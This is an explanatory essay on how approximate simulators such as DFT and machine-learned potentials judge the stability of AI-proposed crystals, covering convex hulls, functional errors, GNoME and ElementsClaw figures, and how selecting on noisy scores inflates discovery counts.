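# Overseeing AI scientific discovery when the verifier is only an approximate simulator

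## How a simulator comes to judge AI-proposed crystals

Computational materials discovery uses computers to search for solid compounds that nobody has yet made, including candidates for batteries, solar cells, semiconductors and superconductors. AI systems now propose many of these compounds, far more than any laboratory could test, so researchers usually rely on a physics simulation to decide which crystals count as stable and new. The simulation is the verifier, meaning whatever accepts or rejects a proposed discovery. A verifier can also be a formula, an experiment or a person. The simulation is only approximate, and nobody will ever check most of the crystals it accepts.

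AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. These methods replace full human inspection with an easier check, so they are only as good as that check. Materials discovery is an unusually concrete case because the check is a program with published equations, and researchers can pay for laboratory experiments to find out whether the program was right.

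### What the simulation takes in and puts out

Bartel's *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids* defines an inorganic crystal by its composition (which elements, in what proportions) and its structure (how the atoms arrange themselves into a repeating pattern). Diamond and graphite, for example, have the same composition but different structures. An AI-proposed crystal is therefore little more than the dimensions of one repeating box and a list of the atoms inside it. The crystal is stable under given conditions if no rearrangement of its atoms would lower the energy.

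Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard way to compute that energy. A DFT program takes the elements and positions of the atoms and returns their total energy and the force on each atom. Usually it then moves the atoms slightly along those forces and computes again, repeating until they settle into a nearby energy minimum. This process is called relaxation.

DFT greatly reduces the computation needed by describing electrons through their overall density instead of tracking how each one interacts with all the others. An exact rule for getting the energy from the density provably exists, but nobody knows its form, as *Exchange-Correlation Functionals in 2D Materials* (2025) explains. Every DFT calculation therefore uses a chosen approximation, the exchange-correlation functional. PBE, a common choice for large searches, uses the density and how steeply it changes. The newer r2SCAN also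 uses the kinetic energy of the electrons, which places it one level above PBE in the ranking by accuracy and computing requirements that *Hybrid HPC-Quantum Simulations* (2026) describes. The two functionals can give different results for the same crystal.

A machine-learned potential is a neural network that imitates DFT. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) describes the "universal" kind, which covers much of the periodic table and predicts energies, forces and relaxed geometries with a tiny fraction of the computation DFT needs. Because it is trained on DFT results, even a potential that matched DFT perfectly would reproduce DFT's errors.

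### The convex hull

Yang (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, stresses that a crystal's total energy, whatever approximation produced it, measures stability only when compared with that of a reference state. The obvious reference is the pure elements. A compound's formation energy is its energy minus that of the same atoms in elemental form, per atom, and a negative value means that the compound will not decompose into its elements. Many such compounds would still decompose into other compounds. Of the 85,014 lowest-energy structures that Bartel counts in the Materials Project, a large open database of DFT results, 46,582 have a negative formation energy but are unstable against some mixture of competing phases.

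The convex hull accounts for competing phases. Each known phase (a composition in a particular structure) is a point on a graph, with composition on the horizontal axis and formation energy on the vertical. The hull is like a string pulled tight underneath the points, from one pure element to the other. Its height at any composition is the lowest energy that any mixture of the known phases can reach. A phase on the hull counts as stable. For any other phase, the vertical distance down to the hull is the energy above hull, the energy per atom that the crystal could release by decomposing. It is given in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* treats values over 200 meV per atom as a sign that a compound may be impossible to make, though it adds that this limit varies a good deal with the chemistry.

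A and B are two invented elements. The database holds two of their compounds, AB and AB₂, and an AI system proposes a third, A₂B.

| Phase | Share of B atoms | Formation energy (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A₂B (candidate) | 1/3 | −0.38 |
| AB | 1/2 | −0.60 |
| AB₂ | 2/3 | −0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The candidate's formation energy is −0.38 eV per atom, well below zero. But its three atoms could instead separate into one atom of pure A and one unit of AB, a mixture with an energy of (1 × 0 + 2 × −0.60) / 3 = −0.40 eV per atom. The candidate is therefore 20 meV per atom above the hull, and the verifier rejects it.

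If AB is missing from the table, perhaps because nobody has computed it yet, the best remaining mixture is pure A and AB₂, with half of the atoms in each, at (1.5 × 0 + 1.5 × −0.45) / 3 = −0.225 eV per atom. The candidate's energy hasn't changed, but it is now 155 meV per atom below that of the best mixture. The candidate therefore becomes a corner of a new hull, with an energy above hull of zero, and is listed as a discovery. The size of the margin doesn't reveal the mistake, since 155 meV looks much more secure than the 20 meV by which the candidate failed when AB was included.

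All the points on such a plot have to come from the same method, because one method's errors partly cancel when its results are subtracted from each other, while the errors of two different methods may not. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that generate crystals, used a learned potential to score candidates against two hulls, one built from DFT energies and one rebuilt with the potential itself. The scores against the rebuilt hull agreed better with full DFT.

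### GNoME

The best-known use of these methods is GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), which Google DeepMind published in November 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop with four stages.

The loop begins by generating candidate crystals in two ways. The first swaps elements in a known crystal, sometimes replacing only some of an element's atoms, and it produced more than a billion candidates over the life of the project. The second starts from only a chemical formula. If a network predicts that the formula is within 50 meV per atom of stability, a program generates 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

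Ten graph neural networks then filtered the swapped crystals. These networks treat atoms as nodes, link close neighbours, and predict the energy of the whole crystal. They predicted each candidate's energy at 20 different volumes, and the filter used the lowest prediction. The cut-off, again 50 meV per atom, was set loosely to avoid losing good crystals that had not yet relaxed. In the main search, only the structure with the lowest predicted energy at each composition went on to the next stage.

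That stage uses DFT, with the PBE functional and settings modeled on the Materials Project's. The program relaxes each surviving crystal, computes its energy and compares that energy with those of the competing phases.

Finally, the new energies become training data for the next networks, and the stable crystals become templates for further swaps. Merchant and colleagues ran this cycle six times. The networks' average error relative to DFT energies fell from 21 meV per atom in the first round, when they were trained on about 69,000 materials, to 11 in the last. The hit rate, the share of filtered candidates that DFT calculations then showed to be stable, rose from under 6% to over 80% on the element-swapping route, and from under 3% to 33% on the formula route.

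The 80% measures how well the networks predict DFT results. The loop includes no laboratory measurements to check whether those results are correct.

Three numbers from the paper became famous, and each counts something different.

The largest figure, 2.2 million, is the number of structures whose computed energy fell below the earlier hull, drawn from databases as they stood in 2021. Many of these structures compete with one another. Two new crystals in the same chemical system can both fall below the old hull even though one makes the other unstable.

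Merchant and colleagues therefore recalculated the hull with the old and new structures together, and about 381,000 of the new ones remained on it. This is the number of predicted stable materials, roughly a sixth of the larger figure. The surviving older entries bring the total to 421,000. Adding GNoME's crystals also removed at least 5,000 previously "stable" entries from the hull, and Merchant and colleagues say that future discoveries could do the same to GNoME's.

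The third number, 736, is the only one that involves laboratory work. It is the number of GNoME structures that match an entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of experimentally determined crystals. The team searched the catalogue in January 2023 and found 4,235 compositions in common with its own list, of which 736 also matched on structure. Only 184 of those were new discoveries since the project began. The matching was strict, so the true overlap may be larger. Chemists choose what to make for their own reasons, so the compounds they made are not a random sample of the list. The 736 matches therefore show that the method can find real crystals, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the other entries are wrong.

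The public announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), was worded more loosely. It described 2.2 million new crystals, equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, and said that outside laboratories had independently created 736 "of these new structures". Materials chemists soon disputed how many of the listed crystals counted as new materials.

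Even the figure of 381,000 depends on how close to the hull a crystal must be to count. In August 2024 Google DeepMind widened the released list to everything within 1 meV per atom of the hull, and the total passed 520,000, an increase of more than a third. That tolerance is smaller than the precision of the Materials Project's own energies above hull, which the project puts at no better than several meV.

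### From cheap checks to costly ones

GNoME used two verifiers in sequence, a learned model and then DFT. Researchers can check further by making the compound and measuring it, and by finding out whether it is useful.

The time needed to check a proposed crystal ranges from milliseconds to years. A potential trained on GNoME's data needs about 14 milliseconds for a 50-atom system on one graphics processor. A DFT relaxation commonly takes hours, and Merchant and colleagues report that r2SCAN calculations took on average five times as long as PBE ones. Yan Zeng of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Chemistry World that one or two attempts at making a compound by solid-state synthesis take a person a day or two. In *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026), a Guangming Daily article of December 2026, the secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society puts the path from laboratory discovery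 to engineering use at 10 to 20 years. In the same article, the physicist and Nobel laureate Konstantin Novoselov is reported as saying that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery in the past five or six years.

Sensible projects run the checks that need the least compute first. *Inverse design of superconductors and semiconductors with differentiable foundation models* (2026), for example, scored semiconductor candidates with a learned potential, kept those within 50 meV per atom of a hull built with that same potential, and used DFT only for the top candidates. But because fewer candidates survive each stage, the largest counts are always of candidates that only the least demanding checks have approved.

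Counts like these are still appearing. Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, reported that Alibaba's Damo Academy unveiled ElementsClaw on 3 July 2026. ElementsClaw is an AI agent that looks for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The primary paper, *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026), came out in April and reports that the agent screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU hours, about 0.04 seconds each, and found 68,000 "high-confidence" candidates. A Chinese science-press report, *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026), repeated the figures and added that Damo Academy had opened the whole set of 2.4 million to other researchers.

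ElementsClaw's 2.4 million crystals come from existing databases, including GNoME's, after a filter that removes those more than 80 meV per atom above the hull. ElementsClaw therefore builds on the simulation results of earlier projects. The 68,000 are the crystals selected using two further learned models. One predicts the critical temperature and was trained on DFT-calculated critical temperatures for 1,227 materials. The other separates superconductors from other materials and was trained on 158 positive and 385 negative examples from the literature. The paper defines a high-confidence superconductor as a crystal for which the first model predicts a critical temperature above 4 kelvin and the second gives a confidence above 0.5.

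Before the second model was available, Li and colleagues searched the literature for 1,524 materials whose critical temperature the first model had predicted to be above 4 kelvin. They found a clear answer for 543, of which 158 (29%) were superconductors. The share rose to 72% where the prediction exceeded 15 kelvin. The second model separates the superconductors from the rest of these literature examples almost perfectly, but the examples are few and only partly resemble the 2.4 million. The team also confirmed four headline superconductors in the laboratory, with critical temperatures from 2.5 to 6.5 kelvin. That is a real success, but laboratory tests are expensive, and the classification of nearly all of the 68,000 still rests on the learned models.

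### Three ways for the verdict to be wrong

A simulator can go wrong in three ways, and the invented compound A₂B, 20 meV above its hull, is enough to separate them.

The simulator can miscalculate. Suppose the functional puts the energy of A₂B 25 meV per atom too low and gets everything else right. The candidate then falls below the hull even though the reference set is complete. Errors of that size are not unusual. Hart and Pursley found that databases sharing the same functional typically differ by 6 to 8 meV per atom on the same metallic crystal, and a minority of entries differ by far more.

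A simulator's calculation can also be correct without answering the chemist's question. Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* states that its hulls describe matter at absolute zero and zero pressure, but a chemist wants to know what will form in a hot furnace and remain after cooling. Merchant and colleagues list what remains open between their predictions and applications: transitions between competing structures, atomic vibrations, the entropy of different atomic arrangements and, ultimately, whether anyone can make the compound. Bartel points out that chemists have also made many thousands of compounds that are unstable according to DFT calculations at absolute zero, though some of those results are simply miscalculations. ElementsClaw had a different mismatch with Zr₂VRe₃, a compound of zirconium, vanadium and rhenium. The team chose it for its high predicted critical temperature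 and made the intended crystal, but it showed almost no superconductivity. Li and colleagues attribute this to magnetic vanadium atoms, whose effect the DFT-based training data did not capture.

The reference set can also be incomplete, as when AB was missing from the table. Nobody has a full list of competing phases except for the simplest systems. *Space Group Conditional Flow Matching* (2025), which presents a crystal generator, acknowledges that its hull is an empirical estimate and may share no points with the true hull. Researchers usually check novelty against the same set, so a gap in it can make a known crystal look new as well as make an unstable one look stable.

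ElementsClaw found an apparent case of this in GNoME's data. GNoME listed Zr₄VRe₇ with an orthorhombic structure, whose repeating unit is a rectangular box with three unequal sides. ElementsClaw's model predicted that a hexagonal arrangement of the same atoms would have a lower energy, and the team got the hexagonal form when they made the compound. A more precise calculation on the orthorhombic crystal would not have exposed the problem, because the hexagonal structure was missing from the comparison.

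## Errors in density functional theory and in the models that imitate it

Even with a complete list of competing phases, DFT could misjudge whether a crystal is stable, because it only approximates their energies. Its errors commonly reach tens of meV per atom, about the size of the margins that separate stable crystals from unstable ones. Some of these errors cancel when the hull energy is subtracted from the crystal's energy, but others remain, so a single accuracy figure for DFT is a poor guide to any particular discovery.

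### What the functional has to approximate

A DFT program adds up four contributions to the energy of the electrons:

total energy = kinetic energy + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion within the electron cloud + exchange-correlation energy

The kinetic term treats the electrons as if they did not interact, and the repulsion term treats them as a smooth cloud of charge. Programs can compute both terms, and the attraction to the nuclei, very accurately. The exchange-correlation energy, whose exact form nobody knows, covers everything the other terms leave out, mainly the way electrons avoid one another.

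Physicists know some mathematical conditions that the exact functional must satisfy, and they use these to constrain their approximations. Kothakonda, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the r2SCAN density functional for the thermodynamic stability of solids*, note that SCAN satisfies all 17 known conditions for functionals of its kind. Its successor, r2SCAN, satisfies all but one and is more numerically stable. But the 17 conditions don't determine a unique functional, and two functionals that satisfy nearly the same conditions can still give different energies.

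The best-known failure is self-interaction error. The single electron in a hydrogen atom has no other electron to repel it, but the repulsion term still includes a repulsion between its charge cloud and itself. The exact functional would cancel this spurious energy completely, while PBE cancels only part of it. Spreading the electron out reduces what remains, so PBE tends to spread electrons too widely. This matters little in a simple metal, where the outer electrons are spread out anyway, but much more for the d electrons of transition metals and the f electrons of elements such as cerium, which occupy compact orbitals close to the nucleus. *MP-ALOE* (2025), which presents r2SCAN calculations for training learned potentials, lists this spreading among PBE's weaknesses, along with its description of the weak bonds that hold some solids together.

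The usual correction for d and f electrons is the Hubbard U, an energy penalty that pushes them back into compact orbitals. Researchers choose its size, often by fitting to experiments on one class of compounds, and a value that works for oxides may not work for sulfides.

PBE also predicts formation energies less accurately when one of a compound's elements is a gas. In *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability*, Bartel, Weimer and colleagues (2018) explain that PBE makes fluorine gas too stable, so every fluoride looks less stable relative to its elements than it really is. Across the compounds they tested, PBE's average error in formation energy was 250 meV per atom when one of the elements was a gas and 138 meV per atom when none was.

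Databases deal with such errors by adding fitted corrections. In the simplest version, a program shifts the energy of each element by the amount that brings the calculated formation energies closest to the measured ones. When Bartel and colleagues did this for every element, PBE's average error fell from 196 to 100 meV per atom. The shifts depend on which compounds go into the fit and need not correspond to anything physical. Antimony, for instance, gets the same shift in compounds where it gives up electrons as in compounds where it takes them.

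Materials Project's *Anion and GGA/GGA+U Mixing* describes corrections for elements that carry negative charge in a solid. Materials Project's *Database Versions*, a log of changes to the database, reports that a 2021 revision of the scheme reduced the overall error in formation energies by 7%. When the revised scheme can't estimate the charge on each atom, it corrects only the element that attracts electrons most strongly. MoCl₅O, a compound of molybdenum, chlorine and oxygen, lost its chlorine correction this way, and its calculated stability fell. The log also records that, in a November 2023 version, the project withdrew every compound containing ytterbium because the simplified description of that element's inner electrons, rather than the functional, had given wrong energies.

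Finally, these calculations omit temperature and describe motionless atoms at absolute zero. Bartel and colleagues computed vibrations and heat capacities for 647 structures and found that warming them to room temperature changed the formation energy by only about 7 meV per atom on average. Entropy has a larger effect at furnace temperatures.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose a functional gets the energy of pure fluorine wrong by a fixed amount per atom. That error enters the formation energy of every fluoride, in proportion to the compound's share of fluorine. But when one fluoride decomposes into two others, both sides of the reaction contain the same number of fluorine atoms, so the error cancels exactly in the reaction energy. Only errors in the energies of the compounds themselves remain, and these partly cancel too if the atoms have similar surroundings before and after the reaction.

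The invented compound A₂B from the previous section does not get the full benefit. It competes with a mixture of AB and pure A, in which one atom in three is in the pure element. If DFT underestimates the energy of pure A by 60 meV per atom, it underestimates the energy of the mixture by 20 meV per atom. That alone would account for the 20 meV by which A₂B was above the hull.

Real compounds show both outcomes. *Data-Driven Prediction of NaCl-Type Entropy-Stabilized Oxide Compositions from First-Principles and Supervised Learning* (2026) gives PBE and r2SCAN energies for several two-metal oxides, measured both against the elements and against the simpler oxides of each metal. For SrZrO₃, an oxide of strontium and zirconium, the two functionals disagree about the formation energy from the elements by 31 kJ/mol, or about 320 meV per atom. Measured against the simpler oxides, SrZrO₃ is stable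 by 11.5 kJ/mol with PBE and 11.6 kJ/mol with r2SCAN, so the disagreement almost entirely cancels.

For CeVO₃, an oxide of cerium and vanadium, the corresponding figures are 5.8 and 18.4 kJ/mol. The remaining disagreement is about 130 meV per atom, more than enough to change whether a compound counts as stable. A likely cause is the localized f electrons of cerium and d electrons of vanadium, whose arrangement can differ between the simpler oxides and CeVO₃. Four other oxides in the same comparison fall in between, with disagreements of roughly 25 to 40 meV per atom.

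Bartel and colleagues examined 56,791 entries in the Materials Project and found that 63% competed only with other compounds, 34% with a mixture of compounds and elements, and 3% with elements alone. The share competing only with compounds rose from 29% for two-element compounds to 75% for four-element ones. These proportions favour DFT, but they describe chemical systems that researchers have already explored. A new crystal in a sparsely explored system may have few known compounds to compete with, which leaves more of the error in the elements uncancelled.

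### How large the errors are

Bartel and colleagues compared DFT with measured energies for 1,012 compounds containing 62 elements. Kothakonda and colleagues later repeated much of the test on 987 of the compounds and added r2SCAN. A narrower 2012 comparison by Hautier, Ong and colleagues covered 135 three-element oxides, measured against simpler oxides, and used PBE with a Hubbard U fitted to transition-metal oxides.

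| Energy compared with experiment | Test set | Average absolute error (meV/atom) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation from the elements | 1,012 compounds | PBE 196, SCAN 88 | Bartel and colleagues |
| Formation from the elements | 987 compounds | PBE 194, SCAN 84, r2SCAN 83 | Kothakonda and colleagues |
| Decomposition into compounds and elements | 415 compounds | PBE about 90, SCAN 73 | Bartel and colleagues |
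| Decomposition into compounds only | 231 compounds | PBE and SCAN about 35 | Bartel and colleagues |
| Decomposition into compounds only | 233 compounds | PBE, SCAN and r2SCAN about 35 | Kothakonda and colleagues |
| Formation from simpler oxides | 135 oxides | PBE with Hubbard U 24 | Hautier and colleagues |

PBE's error can therefore be correctly given as nearly 200 meV per atom or as 35, because the two figures measure different quantities. The lower figure is usually the relevant one for stability. Fitted corrections to the elemental energies don't change it, because those energies cancel. Even where elements are among the competing phases, the corrections improved agreement by only about 2 meV per atom.

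An error of 35 meV per atom is also close to the smallest error such a test can detect. Bartel and colleagues had two independent experimental sources for 228 compounds, and these differed by 30 meV per atom on average. Some of the apparent error in DFT must therefore come from the measurements.

The oxide figure of 24 warrants more caution, because simpler oxides are not always the compounds that most limit an oxide's stability. Bartel and colleagues found that four garnets, minerals with four elements, looked 69 meV per atom more stable when compared only with two-element compounds than when compared with the full hull.

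Chemists have made and measured every compound in these tests. An AI-proposed crystal has no such measurement, and it may combine elements in ways that the test set barely covers. Bartel and colleagues warn that the error can be far above average in chemistries where a functional is known to perform poorly, such as PBE with certain transition metals.

### PBE against r2SCAN

r2SCAN more than halves PBE's error in formation energy, yet the two are about equally accurate when compounds compete only with compounds. Nor is r2SCAN better for every material. For alloys made only of transition metals, Kothakonda and colleagues found an average error in formation energy of 70 meV per atom with PBE and 86 with r2SCAN. r2SCAN also overestimated the magnetism of iron by 24%, while PBE was within 2%. *Performance of the strongly constrained and appropriately normed density functional* (2018) had found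 a similar pattern for SCAN on 945 compounds, with a clear gain over PBE for strongly bound compounds and a less obvious one for weakly bound ones.

Each electron keeps others away from its immediate surroundings, leaving a hole in the electron density. A functional must approximate the effect of this hole from the density nearby, which is easier when the hole is compact. In metals, the mobile electrons screen long-range forces and keep the hole very compact, so PBE's simple ingredients suffice. The kinetic-energy ingredient that helps r2SCAN elsewhere is too sensitive to more distant electrons in metals.

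The choice of functional matters more for predicting which structure a compound will adopt. PBE and SCAN gave different lowest-energy structures for about 11% of the 1,012 compositions that Bartel and colleagues tested. *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of lithium boride, one with layers of boron atoms and one with chains. The layered form was lower in energy by 3.5 meV per atom with PBE and by 25.6 with PBEsol, a version of PBE adapted to solids, but higher by 26.6 with r2SCAN. A pipeline built on any one of these functionals would report one form as more stable, with no sign that another functional would reverse the result.

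GNoME's list of stable crystals rests on PBE calculations. The Materials Project has been recalculating these crystals with r2SCAN. A release in June 2026 added 74,052 of them and brought the total to about 117,000, less than a quarter of the more than 520,000 that Google DeepMind has released. The project plans to publish the rest later. The project's log doesn't give the number of recalculated crystals that stayed on the hull, so it doesn't show how many of GNoME's stability findings depend on the choice of PBE.

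When only some phases in a chemical system have been recalculated with r2SCAN, substituting their new energies for the PBE ones would distort the hull, because the two sets of formation energies can differ by hundreds of meV per atom. The Materials Project therefore uses a mixing scheme that takes each energy difference between structures from a single functional. The project has given preference to the mixed results on its website since December 2024. In October 2026 it corrected inconsistencies in the code behind the mixed hulls, so a crystal's listed stability could change without anyone recalculating the crystal. The hulls based on a single functional did not change.

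### What a small margin is worth

To illustrate the effect of errors this large, suppose DFT places a candidate 10 meV per atom below the best mixture of competing phases. Suppose also that the error in this margin is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom. The candidate is stable unless DFT overestimates its stability by more than 10 meV per atom, a third of a standard deviation, so the chance that it is stable is about 63%.

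A standard deviation of 30 corresponds to an average absolute error of 24, the figure for the 135 oxides. The same calculation with other errors from the table above gives:

| Average absolute error (meV/atom) | 10 meV below | 50 meV below | 100 meV below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (oxides against simpler oxides) | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 35 (compounds only) | 59% | 87% | 99% |
| 90 (compounds and elements, PBE) | 54% | 67% | 81% |

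These percentages don't account for how common stable crystals were among the candidates. If they were rare, the true chances are lower, and choosing the best-scoring candidates lowers them further. The calculation also assumes the reference set is complete.

Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly, and related compounds share them. PBE's errors for similar cerium oxides, for example, will probably have the same sign. If a thousand crystals each have a 63% chance of being stable, about 630 will be stable on average. But if they all come from one chemical family, the true number could be far higher or lower, and adding more crystals from that family would not average the error away.

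### Learned potentials near the threshold

A learned potential adds its own error to that of DFT. Matbench Discovery, a 2025 benchmark by Riebesell and colleagues, measures this added error on about 257,000 candidate crystals. Each model receives an unrelaxed structure and predicts how far the relaxed crystal will lie from the DFT hull. Marcial and colleagues put the typical error in these tests at around 20 meV per atom. That is less than 1% of the formation energy of a strongly bound oxide such as SrZrO₃, but as large as many margins of stability.

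False positives concentrate near the threshold. Suppose a potential has normally distributed errors, with a mean absolute error of 20 meV per atom. It would wrongly accept about 34% of the crystals that DFT places 10 meV above the hull, 2% of those at 50 meV, and almost none at 100 meV. The share of false positives on its final list depends heavily on how many candidates lie just above the hull, which cannot be determined from the average error.

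Average errors can also hide kinds of material on which a potential fails badly. Marcial and colleagues looked for such failures by using each of 12 potentials to search for the crystal structures of 12 compounds. Each search began with 100 random arrangements of the atoms and evolved them over 100 generations, mutating and recombining the structures and relaxing each one with the potential. This is a harder test than scoring ready-made crystals, because the search can reach arrangements that the training data didn't cover. Most of the potentials nevertheless found the correct structure for most of the compounds.

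All 12 potentials failed on silver perchlorate, AgClO₄. In its real structure, each chlorine atom is surrounded by four oxygen atoms. The potentials instead gave the lowest energies to false structures containing separate oxygen molecules, at least 157 meV per atom below the real one. Marcial and colleagues attribute this to training data with too few examples of molecular oxygen in solids. The 12 potentials differ widely in design but made the same error, so agreement among several potentials is weak evidence when their training data share a gap.

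Errors can also be concentrated in compounds containing particular elements. Mok, Back and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Predicate-Guided Language Agents for Inverse Design of Perovskite Oxides*, checked a potential called UMA against DFT on 14 oxides before letting an AI system use it to design new ones. The average energy error was 43 meV per atom for bulk crystals and 562 for their surfaces. Without the compounds containing lanthanum, the surface error fell to 14. The sample is small, but the overall surface average alone would have overstated the error for the oxides without lanthanum and understated it for those with it.

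### The "Proof-Carrying Materials" tests

*Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a much more alarming result. CHGNet, a widely used potential, missed 93% of the DFT-stable materials when it was the only filter on 25,000 entries from the data behind Matbench Discovery, and 53% of the materials it accepted were unstable. The paper's method searches automatically for compositions on which a potential fails, marks out a region where the potential seems reliable, and states the conclusion as a proof that the software Lean can check.

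There are reasons to doubt that this measures CHGNet's ability to judge stability. The filter accepted 7% of the stable materials and, by the reported false-positive rate, 10.7% of the unstable ones, so choosing at random would have worked better. In a second simulation on 10,000 materials, Basu and Chakraborty accepted a crystal whenever CHGNet predicted forces below a set limit. This rule accepted 68% of the stable materials, but only 56% of the crystals it accepted were stable, compared with 57% of the whole collection, so it did not separate stable from unstable crystals either.

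The force tests use artificial structures, in which a program places the atoms at positions derived from the golden ratio. This avoids accidental symmetry but ignores how atoms bond. Basu and Chakraborty argue that a potential that has learned the chemistry of a composition should predict reasonable forces for any arrangement of its atoms. For one such structure of an alloy with seven copper atoms to one zinc, DFT gave a maximum force of 557 eV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), and CHGNet gave 36. The disagreement is real, but it concerns violently distorted structures. Marcial and colleagues, by comparison, relaxed their crystals until the largest force was below 0.05 eV per ångström.

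The definition of failure is a bigger problem. Basu and Chakraborty count a potential as failing whenever it predicts a force above 50 eV per ångström. By this measure, CHGNet failed on 31% of 5,000 structures, TensorNet on 76% and MACE on 73%. But DFT's forces exceeded 50 eV per ångström on all 18 structures for which the paper compares forces directly. A potential that reproduced DFT's forces exactly would have failed on all 18, while CHGNet passed most of them by underestimating the forces.

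Basu and Chakraborty also conclude that the potentials mostly fail on different structures, which would make it useful to run several of them. Their counts don't support this well. Of CHGNet's 1,553 failures, 1,335 were also failures for MACE, and 94% of MACE's failures were also failures for TensorNet. The near-zero correlations they report concern the size of the predicted forces, not whether the same structures fail.

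The formal proofs do not correct these errors. As Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge, Lean checks the reasoning, not the physics. The proofs assume that DFT is accurate to 100 meV per atom, and they tolerate an error of 2,000 meV per atom in the potential. A certificate with those limits can be valid and still have no bearing on whether a crystal lies 20 meV above or below the hull.

### A closer copy of PBE

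Marcial and colleagues provide better evidence of how closely the newest potentials match DFT. For most of the potentials, they gathered between 500 and 870 low-energy structures across 11 compounds. They compared each potential's energies with those from the DFT functional it imitates, after removing any constant offset for each compound. The typical disagreement was 3.4 meV per atom for EquiformerV3, 4.3 for PET-OAM, 4.5 for eSEN and 22 for M3GNet, a potential from 2022. The spread among the functionals PBE, PBEsol and r2SCAN was similar to M3GNet's disagreement on the same kind of comparison, so the best potentials reproduced PBE more closely than the three functionals agreed with one another.

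This comparison is easier to get right than a stability test because it ranks different structures of the same compound, so an offset that is constant within each compound cancels. The offset doesn't cancel in a convex hull, which compares different compounds.

The search also showed that models that imitate PBE faithfully can reproduce its errors. For Na₂CN₂, a compound of sodium, carbon and nitrogen, the search found a loosely packed structure that PBE places 1.9 meV per atom below the known one. Every other functional that Marcial and colleagues tried placed it 16 to 56 meV per atom above the known one. EquiformerV3, PET-OAM and eSEN all ranked this false structure lowest, in agreement with PBE. PET-MAD, which imitates PBEsol, found the known structure.

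A more accurate potential still inherits DFT's error. In an illustrative case, DFT's error has a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom and the potential adds an independent error of 20, for a total of √(30² + 20²) ≈ 36. Cutting the potential's error to 5 lowers the total to about 30.4, and eliminating it lowers the total to 30. For a candidate that appears to lie 10 meV below its competitors, replacing the original potential with one that reproduces DFT perfectly raises the chance of true stability only from 61% to 63%. On a benchmark that uses DFT as its answer key, the same change would reduce the measured error from 20 to zero.

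Potentials trained on r2SCAN data, such as the dataset in *MP-ALOE*, replace PBE's errors with r2SCAN's. The two functionals can also make the same error. For a layered compound of carbon, yttrium and iodine, both gave the lowest energy to a tilted variant of the structure that experimenters had reported. PBEsol, and functionals that include the weak forces between layers, favoured the reported structure.

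## Why selecting on an approximate score inflates the count of discoveries

Researchers use DFT to compute the energies of many crystals and keep those that score best. This favours crystals whose errors happen to make them look stable, so the accepted crystals are, as a group, less stable than their scores suggest, even when DFT is right on average. The errors would do less damage if researchers picked one crystal in advance and computed only its energy. The selection effect usually grows with the number of candidates, and AI systems have greatly increased that number.

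### The optimizer's curse

Let T be a candidate's true stability in meV per atom, measured against the average candidate in the search, so that a positive value means more stable than average. The simulator returns M = T + E, where E is its error. Assume that T and E are normally distributed, independent of each other and centred on zero. The best estimate of T from M is then a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of T and M divided by the variance of M. Because E is independent of T, the covariance is simply var(T), which gives:

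expected T, given M = M × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Unless the simulator is perfect, only a fraction of a crystal's apparent advantage is real. If true stabilities have a standard deviation of 40 meV per atom and the simulator's errors have one of 30, that fraction is 40² / (40² + 30²) = 0.64, so a crystal that scores 100 meV per atom better than average is really about 64 meV per atom better.

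The fraction also depends on the candidates. If their true stabilities have a standard deviation of only 15 meV, the fraction falls to 0.2, and the same score of 100 means an expected advantage of 20. The simulator is as accurate as before, but most of the variation in its scores is now error. The fraction falls whenever a pipeline's early filters remove the obviously poor crystals and leave candidates of similar quality.

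The earlier estimate gave a candidate that DFT places 10 meV per atom below its competitors a 63% chance of being stable, assuming DFT's error has a standard deviation of 30 meV. That estimate leaves out the pool the candidate was drawn from. Suppose the pool's members lie 50 meV above the hull on average, with a standard deviation of 40 meV. The candidate's score is 60 meV below the pool average, but its true energy is expected to be only about 38 meV below it, or about 12 meV above the hull. Its chance of being stable drops to roughly 31%.

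Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem in business decisions, where analysts rank projects by estimated value and then find that the top project falls short of its estimate. In one of their examples, reproduced in the wiki entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three options are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of one, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest of a thousand such estimates averages about 3.2, and the highest of a million about 4.9. If a million crystals were all equally stable and DFT's errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom, the best-looking crystal would appear almost 150 meV per atom more stable than it is.

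Real candidates differ in quality, and the expected disappointment shrinks as their true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and replaced some figures in a correction to the paper, but this result still held.

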